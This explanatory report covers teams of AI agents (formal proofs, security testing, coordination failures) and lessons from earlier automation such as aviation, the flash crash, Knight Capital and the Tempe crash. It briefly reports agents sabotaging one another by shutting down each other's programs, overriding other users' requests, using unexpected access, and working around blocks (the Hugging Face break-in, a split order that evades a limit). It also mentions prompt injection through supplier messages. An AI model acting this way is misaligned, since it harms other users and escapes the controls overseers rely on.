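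In September 2026, Anthropic published the first complete formal proof. Dozens of agents had worked on it for 11 days, writing 13 million lines of Lean and using about six billion output tokens. One researcher, Tianyi Peng, directed them with occasional instructions such as "Jacobian as a scheme sounds high priority".

Several earlier attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. The agents succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform that Peng and colleagues built. The platform records which smaller statements each theorem depends on, so an agent can find one that is ready to prove. DAPLab (2026), Peng's group at Columbia University, credits the platform with making the proof possible. Peng also works for Anthropic, so the two accounts are not independent.

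In November, Zhang, Peng and colleagues reported that 1,000 agents had reproduced the proof in 28.7 hours, about nine times as fast as the first project, without a researcher steering them. The agents also used a third as many output tokens. However, they ran on a newer model and started with 60 statements that outlined a route to the proof, plus 47 results that the first project had already proved, so we can't tell how much of the extra speed came from having more agents.

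The 28.7 hours also exclude failed experiments. When the researchers tried teams of 100 agents on one shared machine, they had to stop or restart more than half the runs because the machine ran out of memory, storage or processing power. They then gave each agent its own virtual machine. At Fable 5.2's public price of $40 per million output tokens, the output alone would cost about $240,000 for the first proof and $80,000 for the second.

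In October, Axiom Math, a company that builds AI for mathematics, completed an even longer proof, of the classification of finite simple groups. The classification lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetries. Its original proof runs to about 15,000 pages by roughly 100 mathematicians. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), its staff directed dozens of agents that wrote 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days. The project exposed many small errors in the published proof and 34 more significant problems that needed resolving.

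People did much more of the work on this project than on the Fermat proof. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, names 31 human contributors and includes the initial plan given to the agents. The 24 days therefore measure speed, not how much human labour the agents saved. In November, Axiom announced another 16 million lines in *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean*, which covers a 7,500-page reference work on algebraic geometry.

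### Why automatic checking matters

The Fermat proof uses 29,500 intermediate theorems. If they were unchecked and each independently had a 99.99% chance of being correct, the chance that all were correct would be only about 5% (0.9999²⁹⁵⁰⁰).

Lean, a proof checker, rejects any proof with a faulty step, so an agent can build on a theorem without having to trust the agent that proved it. A bad attempt wastes tokens but does not end up in the finished proof. This makes adding agents much safer than in a chain where each agent has to trust the previous one's output.

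Lean cannot check whether a formal statement means what its author intended. Anthropic therefore used another program to confirm that the theorem its agents had proved matched the version of Fermat's Last Theorem in Mathlib, Lean's main library. People can check that short statement much more easily than 13 million lines of proof.

Most work has no equivalent of Lean, the software that checks mathematical proofs. Reid and colleagues explain that agents do well at programming because software can test code and mistakes show up quickly, whereas a qualified person has to assess legal work.

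The two projects also don't prove that such work requires a team of agents, because neither company reported giving one agent the same budget. FormaTheoria, a system led by researchers at Tsinghua University that is formalising parts of the same classification, provides better evidence on speed. Han Yangmei (2026) reports in *China Science Daily* that running independent tasks in parallel made it 4.2 times as fast. The system still made changes one at a time if they could affect the whole project, which limits how much extra agents can help.

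One FormaTheoria run lasted more than nine days, which is evidence that agents can work for long periods. But FormaTheoria paused and asked a person whenever it found something doubtful. Over about seven months, it produced more than 994,000 lines of code and completed four major theorems.

These achievements are in checking known mathematics, not discovering new mathematics. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand* reports that a mathematician with a five-year grant to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem thinks the result shows how far formalisation has come but adds nothing to our understanding of mathematics.

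### One agent with the same budget

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi re-examined nine published studies that compared teams of agents with single agents or models. In 474 comparisons, the single agent could answer several times or otherwise had a budget similar to the team's. The team did no better in 74% of these, and its accuracy was 4.2 percentage points lower on average. In the 114 comparisons that deliberately matched or capped a resource, the average gap was only 1.2 points.

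Whether a team beat a single agent often depended on how many times the single agent could answer. In 123 cases, a team beat a single answer and the study also tested repeated answers. The team lost its lead in 53 of those cases when the single agent could answer repeatedly. In one of the nine studies, a single answer was right 67.0% of the time on average, and a five-agent debate was right 71.5% of the time. A simple vote on the five agents' answers before the debate was right 74.7% of the time, so the debate took more computation than the vote and was less accurate.

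This audit can't show how often teams help in general, because six of its nine studies set out to question the benefits of teams. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi acknowledges that the studies are not a random sample. Studies by a method's inventors can instead favor teams. One team method came out 8.9 points ahead on average in its inventors' own comparisons, but 2.4 points behind in a later audit.

He also ran his own experiment with Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that anyone can download. On 250 multiple-choice questions, a debate scored 56.7%, while a vote among 16 separate answers scored 58.1% and used fewer tokens. The difference in accuracy could be due to chance. All the debaters agreed on a wrong answer for 16.4% of questions, while five separate answers all agreed on a wrong one for 2.4%. Someone who treats agreement as a sign of accuracy would be misled much more often after a debate.

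*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) compares single agents with teams on questions that require combining several facts. With equal reasoning budgets, single agents consistently matched or beat teams across three model families. The paper suggests that teams lose information at handoffs because a message may leave out something its sender knew.

### When a team helps

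Most of these experiments used questions that a model can answer without tools, so the results may not apply to long jobs. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), a study from Google and MIT, compared 260 configurations of agents on six kinds of work, including web browsing, software repairs and financial analysis. The configurations all had the same tools, instructions and computing budgets.

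The best team did 80.8% better than a single agent on financial analysis, where an orchestrator could divide the work. This gain is relative, so if one agent had completed 35% of the tasks, the team would have completed about 63%. On a planning task where each step depended on the last, every team design did worse than a single agent, by 39% to 70%. When the total budget is the same, each agent in a team has less to use on its own part, and some of that goes to coordination.

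Teams of agents tended to lose their advantage once a single agent could complete more than about 45% of the tasks. As models improve, work of a given difficulty may therefore require a team less often. The study's formula explained only about 37% of the variation in performance, but it correctly predicted the best design for 87% of the configurations that were not used to build it. The retailer could use such a formula to choose which designs to test, but would still have to test them on its own orders.

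The results also partly support the claim that agents catch one another's mistakes. Errors grew by a factor of 17.2 in teams whose agents worked separately, but still grew by a factor of 4.4 in teams with a central coordinator that checked the agents' work.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi uses a simple model to explain why discussion can help weak groups and harm strong ones. Suppose each round gives a wrong agent a chance a of becoming right and a right agent a chance b of becoming wrong. Discussion lowers accuracy if the share of agents that were right at the start is above

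a / (a + b).

If a wrong agent has a 30% chance of switching to the right answer (a) and a right agent has a 10% chance of switching to a wrong one (b), discussion improves only groups that start less than 75% right. A group that starts 60% right rises to 66% after one round, while a group that starts 80% right falls to 78%. The model assumes that these chances do not depend on how many other agents agree, which is unlikely to be exactly true. In this model, a software checker that reliably blocks changes from right to wrong brings b close to zero, so discussion can improve even a very accurate group.

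Finding security flaws in software suits a team of agents because they can search different places at once. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test in which 45 agents shared a forum and searched 15 open-source projects. With the Mythos Preview model, the team found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens. Agents that worked separately found 21 flaws using 6.5 million tokens, about a third as many per token.

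That comparison favours the team, because the separate agents were restricted to the core parts of each project, and about half of the team's discoveries were elsewhere. Anthropic judges that the two methods used a similar number of tokens per flaw within the core code. The two methods found only 12 of the same flaws, so a company that wanted to catch as many as possible would have reason to use both.

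### Work that the agents have to share

Agents in the security test could succeed even if a teammate missed something, but they did much worse when their work had to fit together. Anthropic also gave teams of 10 to 80 agents 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game. All the games were bad, with confusing screens and speeds unsuitable for human players. Whether the agents had assigned roles or a chief executive made little difference.

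The older models produced a lot of work that they never combined. In teams of 80, agents running Sonnet 4.6 proposed 876 changes to the game and those running Opus 4.6 proposed 980, but they completed few of them, so counting proposed changes would overstate their productivity. Agents on Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview got most of their changes accepted, mainly by staying out of one another's files. Only agents on Sonnet 5 shared files and still got most of their changes accepted.

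Teams may also fail to use what their members know. In another Anthropic experiment, groups of four agents had to choose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts known to all four agents favoured the worse option, while facts held by individual agents favoured the better one. Groups using Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for groups using the other models. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly almost every time.

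The retailer could avoid this problem by giving one agent all of its own sales and stock figures. But it can't give that agent the supplier's private information, so the two companies' agents have to communicate. A team may then be necessary, even though one fully informed agent would do better.

Paliskara and colleagues found a similar drawback to giving every user a personal agent. They built four simulated settings in which people had to share something, such as a computing budget or money for a group meal. In all four, the group got worse results when each person had their own agent than when one agent served everyone. Some agents overrode other users' requests or made unsupported claims about what those users wanted. The study tested models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba, and was supported by Anthropic's fellowship programme.

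Simple rules helped in some cases. When agents shared a budget, a team leader and clear priorities improved results. When agents ordered group meals, the researchers stopped them from ordering until they had read their messages. This fixed more failed orders than running the job again. The retailer could also make its purchasing agent read the supplier's latest message before committing to an order.

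Uncoordinated agents can sabotage one another when their instructions conflict. Anthropic told three agents to rewrite the same program, each in a different language, without telling them about one another. All of the models it tested sabotaged other agents' work, for example by writing scripts that repeatedly shut down the other agents' programs. With Mythos 5, 98% of the 120 runs ended in a truce, but most runs with the two oldest models ended by force or never settled. Any work destroyed in such a conflict reduces the time saved by using a team of agents.

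### Software, research and the wider economy

Evidence from ordinary work is more mixed than evidence from mathematics. In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported that AI wrote most of its production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The lab had seen no significant speed-up in its overall AI progress, according to Decrypt. A month later, its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said AI's help in building new models was a major factor in the lab's recent gains. Both statements come from the company, and neither separates the effect of teams of agents from that of better individual agents.

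Agents have more trouble when nobody can check the result automatically. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, July) describes how agents tackled two research questions that human researchers had already studied but not published. The agents did all of the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. Two questions are too few to estimate a success rate, but the results show that agents can complete the engineering without producing acceptable research.

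Any effect on the wider economy is still hard to see. The economist Jason Furman wrote in November that signs of productivity gains from AI were "debatable and not large". He estimated that building data centres had raised US economic output by about 0.3%, but that increase came from spending on AI, not from AI making workers more productive. National figures may also take years to reflect a technology that companies are still learning to use.

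### What supervision and repairs cost

The retailer has to count the work people do around its agents to find out whether they save money. Suppose the shops need 200 orders a week, and a buyer earning £30 an hour takes 12 minutes to place each one. Her 40 hours of work cost £1,200. Agents could place the same orders for £100 in model fees, apparently saving £1,100.

If a person spends two minutes reviewing each order, the reviews cost £200 a week. If 5% of the orders still contain a mistake, and each takes an hour and a half to correct, the corrections cost another £450. Together, these costs reduce the weekly saving from £1,100 to £450.

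The retailer can use the same calculation to judge whether a second agent is worth having. If a checking agent doubles the model fees to £200 but cuts the mistakes from 5% to 3%, repairs fall to £270 and the weekly saving rises to £530. The retailer should first test whether its original agent could do as well with the extra £100, for instance by preparing each order twice and comparing the results.

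These figures hold only if every mistake is small. One order for 10,000 kettles that nobody catches would cost £180,000, as much as the original agents save in 400 weeks.

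## How earlier automation earned trust and assigned blame

AI agents that work for hours without supervision are only a few years old, so nobody knows how they perform over decades. Aircraft automation, trading programs, automated vehicles, office robots and the software agents of the 1990s have longer records. In each case, companies made promises about the technology, people had to decide when to rely on it, and somebody had to answer for its failures.

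### Aircraft

Airlines expected automation to make flights safer and reduce their crews' work. Before a new type of airliner can carry passengers, its manufacturer has to convince a regulator that no single fault could destroy the aircraft, and that any combination of faults that could do so is extremely improbable. Regulators usually interpret this as a chance of about one in a billion per hour of flight. The manufacturer can attempt to calculate this probability because an aircraft has a fixed set of parts and functions.

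The industry also learns from mistakes that harmed nobody. Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential reports from US pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics, removed the names and shared the lessons. The aviation regulator normally waives the penalty for an accidental breach if the person reports it within ten days. NASA can't punish anyone, so people have less to fear from admitting an error.

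Fatal accidents per flight have fallen steeply since the 1960s, though better engines, weather forecasts and training also contributed. Certification can still fail, as it did with the Boeing 737 MAX. Software that pushed the plane's nose down relied on a single sensor at a time, and faulty readings led to two crashes that killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. Boeing agreed in 2021 to pay $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge that it had misled the regulator. A jury acquitted the only employee prosecutors charged.

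Pilots are supposed to take over when the automation fails. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, explained why this is a weak safeguard. Her paper is mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from flight decks. Designers who consider people unreliable automate whatever they can and leave the rest to the operators. That includes the hardest work, such as recovering from an unforeseen fault, and the operators now get less practice at it.

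An experienced operator can move a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, but one who is out of practice overshoots and then can't tell whether a fault or his own corrections are causing the swings. He also lacks a feel for what the plant is doing. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get one, but someone answering an alarm doesn't have that time.

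Watching the machine is no easier. After about half an hour, even motivated people can't pay effective attention to a display on which very little happens. An alarm can replace the person watching, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks. If a computer is used because it makes decisions faster and better than people, a person can't check those decisions as they are made and can only judge whether they look acceptable.

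Bainbridge recommends automatic shutdown where stopping is simple and cheap. An aircraft can't stop in mid-air, so pilots need regular practice at flying manually, in a simulator if necessary. She also wants machines to fail obviously, because automatic control can hide a growing fault by compensating for it. For example, if a leaking warehouse roof were ruining stock, the retailer's purchasing agent could hide the problem by ordering replacements, and the shelves would look normal until the budget ran out.

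She advises against faking machine failures to keep operators alert, because the operators would stop trusting the machine. Reviewers might react the same way to the planted errors that Reid and colleagues recommend, although the retailer may want reviewers to be a little distrustful.

The paper draws on other people's studies and does not measure how often these problems cause accidents. The 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447 fits its argument closely. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots, who had little training in flying by hand at high altitude, stalled the aircraft, killing all 228 people on board.

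### Trading programs

Computers made share trading faster and somewhat cheaper, but also let mistakes grow before anyone could react. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about 36 minutes. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) reconstructs the event from trading records for the E-mini, a contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of US shares.

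At 2:32 pm, an investment firm started a program to sell 75,000 of these contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. During the crash, trading per minute was nearly eight times its level earlier in the day, so the program's target rose too. The price fell 5.1% in 13 minutes. According to Kirilenko and colleagues, high-frequency traders (firms whose programs trade in fractions of a second) did not cause the fall but made it worse by taking the last contracts available at each price before slower traders could.

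At 2:45:28 pm, the exchange's software paused trading in the contract for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed, and the contract gained 6.4% over 23 minutes. The researchers recommend more such pauses, although the timing does not prove that the pause caused the recovery. Elsewhere in the market, more than 20,000 trades still took place at prices at least 60% above or below those of a few minutes earlier.

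No one was held responsible for the crash as a whole. Chilton (2010), a member of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), concluded in the statement *Crash Cart* that "there was no one culprit". A London trader, Navinder Sarao, later pleaded guilty to manipulating the market with orders he meant to cancel, but economists disagree about how much he contributed to the crash. In June 2010, a month after the crash, regulators introduced automatic trading pauses for individual shares.

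Two years later, the broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US stock market regulator, traces the loss to a single server. A technician copied new trading software to seven servers but missed the eighth, which still held a program that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new software reused a switch that still started the old program on the eighth server. A counter had originally stopped that program once it filled a customer's order, but Knight had moved the counter in 2005 without retesting the program. The program therefore kept sending orders, turning 212 customer orders into four million trades.

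Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but the emails were not designed as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but Knight's unwanted positions reached $6.65 billion because the limit was not connected to anything that could block an order. The risk-monitoring screen relied on people to watch it and did not display the limits. Staff then made the problem worse by removing the new software from the seven servers where it worked, which started the old program on those servers too.

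A rule adopted in 2010 already required brokers to block orders above preset limits, and their chief executives to certify each year that the controls complied. In March 2012, Knight's chief executive signed a certificate without noticing that, because of a drafting error, it stated only that the company had "processes" to comply. Knight paid a $12 million fine without admitting or denying the findings. The trading loss was far larger than the fine and pushed the company to the edge of bankruptcy, as the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013) reported.

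### The death in Tempe and Britain's response

Developers of automated vehicles promised fewer road deaths. During testing, they relied on safety drivers who could take over. On 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona.

The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) found that Uber's test car detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before hitting her. At 45 miles an hour, the car was then more than 100 metres away. But its system never recognised her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. Uber had also switched off the car's original emergency braking and relied on the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, to handle emergencies. She was looking down towards her phone until about a second before the crash.

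The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also faulted Uber for poor risk assessment, weak supervision of its drivers and a lack of measures against complacency, and Arizona for insufficient oversight of testing. Herzberg, the pedestrian, was crossing outside a crosswalk and had drugs in her blood that could have impaired her judgement. An attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force, so some of the blame placed on Vasquez was fair. But Bainbridge had explained 35 years earlier why people are bad at monitoring automated systems.

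Only Vasquez faced criminal charges. The local prosecutor's office had previously worked with Uber, so another county's attorney, Sheila Polk, reviewed the evidence. Fortune (2019) reported that she found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company. Uber settled with Herzberg's family. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment in pedestrian death* (2023). Commentators often cite the case as an example of a moral crumple zone.

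Britain has since passed a law that assigns responsibility before anything goes wrong. Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, every authorised vehicle must always have an "authorised self-driving entity", a company responsible for ensuring that the vehicle continues to drive safely and legally. The company must be competent and in good financial standing, and a public register lists its name. The goal of the principles for judging safety must be vehicles that are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The government can suspend an authorisation while it investigates a suspected problem.

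Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the person in the driving seat is not criminally liable for how the vehicle drives itself. If the vehicle signals that person to take over, it must allow enough time to prepare and must cope safely if nobody responds. The protection ends when that time runs out, and it never covers someone who deliberately tampers with the system to use it where it is not authorised. A separate 2018 law requires the insurer to compensate people injured by a vehicle that was driving itself. The insurer can then claim against whoever was at fault, so the victim does not have to.

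This scheme has hardly any record yet. Carrilho reports that the government aims to implement it fully in 2027. A permit process for driverless passenger services opened in May 2026, but *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (Popa, 2026) reports that no operator in London had completed even the first stage by September. Wayve and Uber launched their London service under ordinary taxi-style licences, which keep a human driver legally responsible throughout the journey. In *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026), the London Assembly Transport Committee is also not convinced that safety results from US cities will carry over to London's complicated streets.

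### Office robots and the agents of the 1990s

Robotic process automation (RPA) uses programs that imitate a clerk's clicks and typing, for example to copy an invoice from an email into an accounting system. Companies hoped it would lower costs without replacing old software. They could trust it because it followed fixed rules, which they could test on past cases, and because it passed unusual cases to a person. A company that used RPA was responsible for the program's mistakes, much as it was for any other office error.

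Some companies did save money. Mary Lacity, Leslie Willcocks and Andrew Craig reported in 2015 that the phone company Telefónica O2 used more than 160 of these robots to handle at least 400,000 transactions a month, with a return of 650% to 800% over three years. In 2016 the consultancy EY wrote that it had seen 30% to 50% of first RPA projects fail. Both reports are weak evidence, because the first was a case study of a success and EY sold help with such projects. A common problem was that robots stopped working when someone changed the layout of a screen.

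The software agents of the 1990s resemble today's more closely. Pattie Maes at MIT built agents that learned to sort email and schedule meetings by watching their users. Her 1994 article *Agents that Reduce Work and Information Overload* describes two confidence thresholds that users set. An agent suggested an action if its confidence was above the "tell-me" threshold, and took the action if its confidence was above the higher "do-it" threshold. Maes expected users to lower the thresholds as they learned what an agent could do. Her critic Ben Shneiderman preferred predictable tools that left people in direct control.

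General Magic's Telescript, from the same period, sent agents from one computer to another. Each agent carried the identity of whoever it acted for and a permit that limited what it could do, how long it could run and how much it could spend. AT&T opened a network for these agents in 1994 and closed it two years later. At MIT, agents in a market called Kasbah bought and sold goods for people who set a target price and a limit, but the market remained an experiment.

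The United Nations' 1996 model law on electronic commerce treats a message from an automatic system as coming from the person who programmed it or had it programmed. The US Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999 lets a person cancel some transactions after making a mistake with another party's program, if the program gave no chance to correct it. The act's comments treat software as a tool whose user is responsible for the results, but allow courts to reconsider this if software becomes more autonomous.

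### What the records have in common

| | Promise | Basis for trust | Who answered for failures | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft automation | Safer flights, less work for crews | Certification, trained pilots, shared incident reports | Mainly manufacturers and airlines | Far fewer fatal accidents per flight; some crashes when pilots had to take over or override the automation |
| Automated trading | Faster, cheaper trades | Brokers' own controls, under regulators' rules | Knight for its own loss; nobody for the whole flash crash | Cheaper trading, with rare but very fast failures |
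| Automated vehicles | Fewer road deaths | Safety drivers; in Britain, state authorisation | In Tempe, the safety driver in criminal court and Uber through a settlement | Encouraging claims from US cities; almost no record in Britain |
| Office robots | Lower clerical costs | Fixed rules, tests on past cases, people for exceptions | The company that used them | Large savings in some companies, many failed projects |
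| 1990s software agents | Help with email, meetings and shopping | Thresholds, permits and approval set by the user | In law, whoever used the software | Few lasting products |

People were a useful backup only when they had time to act. An office robot could leave an odd invoice for a clerk to check the next morning, and nothing got worse in the meantime. Vasquez had 5.6 seconds, and Knight's staff were losing about $10 million a minute while they looked for the cause. The retailer's reviewers are closer to the clerk's position when they approve an order in advance, but closer to that of Knight's staff when they respond to an alert about orders that agents are already sending.

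Aviation has the best record and the strictest checks, but it had decades to improve designs that changed slowly. An airline can fly the same type of aircraft for 30 years, so what it learns from one incident stays useful. AI companies release new models every few months, so the retailer's vendor may replace the model behind the purchasing agent before anyone finishes investigating the agent's last mistake.

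### Lessons that carry over

Automatic limits are the easiest lesson to transfer. The exchange paused trading for five seconds automatically, while Knight's $2 million limit did nothing because it only existed on paper. The retailer should therefore test that its £25,000 limit actually blocks a larger order, and that a shared limit on total spending blocks many small ones. An automatic stop suits purchasing because missing an hour of kettle orders does little harm. It would be less suitable for an agent that adjusts a hospital's oxygen supply, because that system has to keep running safely.

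Shared incident records should help at least as much with agents as with aircraft, because thousands of companies may be using the same model. Knight had an early warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data to offer real prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that fault without asking whether its other systems could also send bad orders.

Companies often keep such events to themselves unless reporting is compulsory or protects them from punishment. The NTSB does not assign blame, and US law keeps its reports out of lawsuits for damages, which makes it easier to cooperate with its investigators. Investigators also need data and the authority to publish. Regulators released preliminary findings on the flash crash within 12 days, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. But Kirilenko and colleagues could not estimate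 some of the costs of high-frequency trading because the CFTC cut off academics' access to the data after the team's first results.

Naming a responsible party in advance also helps, but that party's signature is useful only if somebody checks what it covers. Knight's chief executive was answerable for the firm's controls and signed a certificate that did not meet the rule. Choosing the right party is also harder for an agent than for a car. A vehicle's authorised company can be the one that built it and keeps it up to date. The retailer's purchasing agent comes from a vendor, but the retailer chooses its instructions, tools and spending limit, and a third company supplies the model. A law could still require one registered company to compensate victims and leave it to recover the money from the others.

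### Where the comparison is weaker

A regulator can test an aircraft or a car because each has a defined job. Under British law, a vehicle is judged by the places and conditions in which it will drive, so a car could qualify for motorways but not for city streets. A general-purpose agent has no such boundaries unless its deployer sets them. The retailer could do the same by approving its agent only for named products and suppliers, but the agent would then be less flexible.

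An agent that reads ordinary language has a weakness that the older machines did not, because it may treat a sentence in a supplier's message as an instruction. A pedestrian can't make a self-driving car ignore red lights by talking to it, and a customer could not have made Knight's order router buy more shares by sending an email. Good results in earlier tests are less reassuring if later messages can change what the agent does.

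Earlier automation also copied faults across many machines. Every 737 MAX had the same faulty software, which is why regulators grounded all of them, and a car maker can send one bad update to its whole fleet. But a fault in a popular AI model could reach beyond one industry, affecting shops, banks and hospitals in the same week. Copying also makes repairs easier, if the vendor can replace the model everywhere and the new version has no new faults.

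The flash crash is the closest precedent for agents that interact with unfamiliar agents. Unrelated programs, each following its own rules, produced a result that none of their owners wanted. But they traded on an exchange that recorded the account behind every trade and could stop them all at once. Two companies that connect their agents could set up similar records and controls. In an open setting, there may be no record of who took part and no one with the power to order a five-second pause.

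### Ordinary automation or something new

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in a 2025 essay that AI is a "normal technology", which people can control with familiar methods such as audits, monitoring and limited permissions. Past failures strongly support this view. At Knight, an old program still had forgotten access to the market, and at PocketOS, a coding agent found a token with powers that nobody knew about. In both cases, a basic limit would have prevented most of the damage, regardless of how capable the software was. Lawyers had also worked out who should be responsible for a program's contracts long before language models existed.

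AI agents arguably differ in kind from earlier automation because they can look for ways around a limit that blocks them. Knight's old program repeated the same step until someone stopped it. The agents that broke into Hugging Face looked for other routes when they could not do their tasks, shared what they found and recruited one another. Nobody had planned those steps, so nobody could have listed them in advance for a certificate. It was also hard to predict how aircraft, or trading programs, would interact with each other, but those systems did not try to get around their own controls.

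Each argument is right about some failures. Most of what could go wrong with the kettle order is ordinary, such as the missing unit, the excessive spending limit and the rushed reviewer, and older remedies suit these problems well. The remedies need strengthening where an agent might try to get around a control. Like Knight, the retailer needs a limit that can stop a program from repeating itself, but this limit must also hold if the purchasing agent splits a refused order into ten smaller ones or asks another agent to place it.
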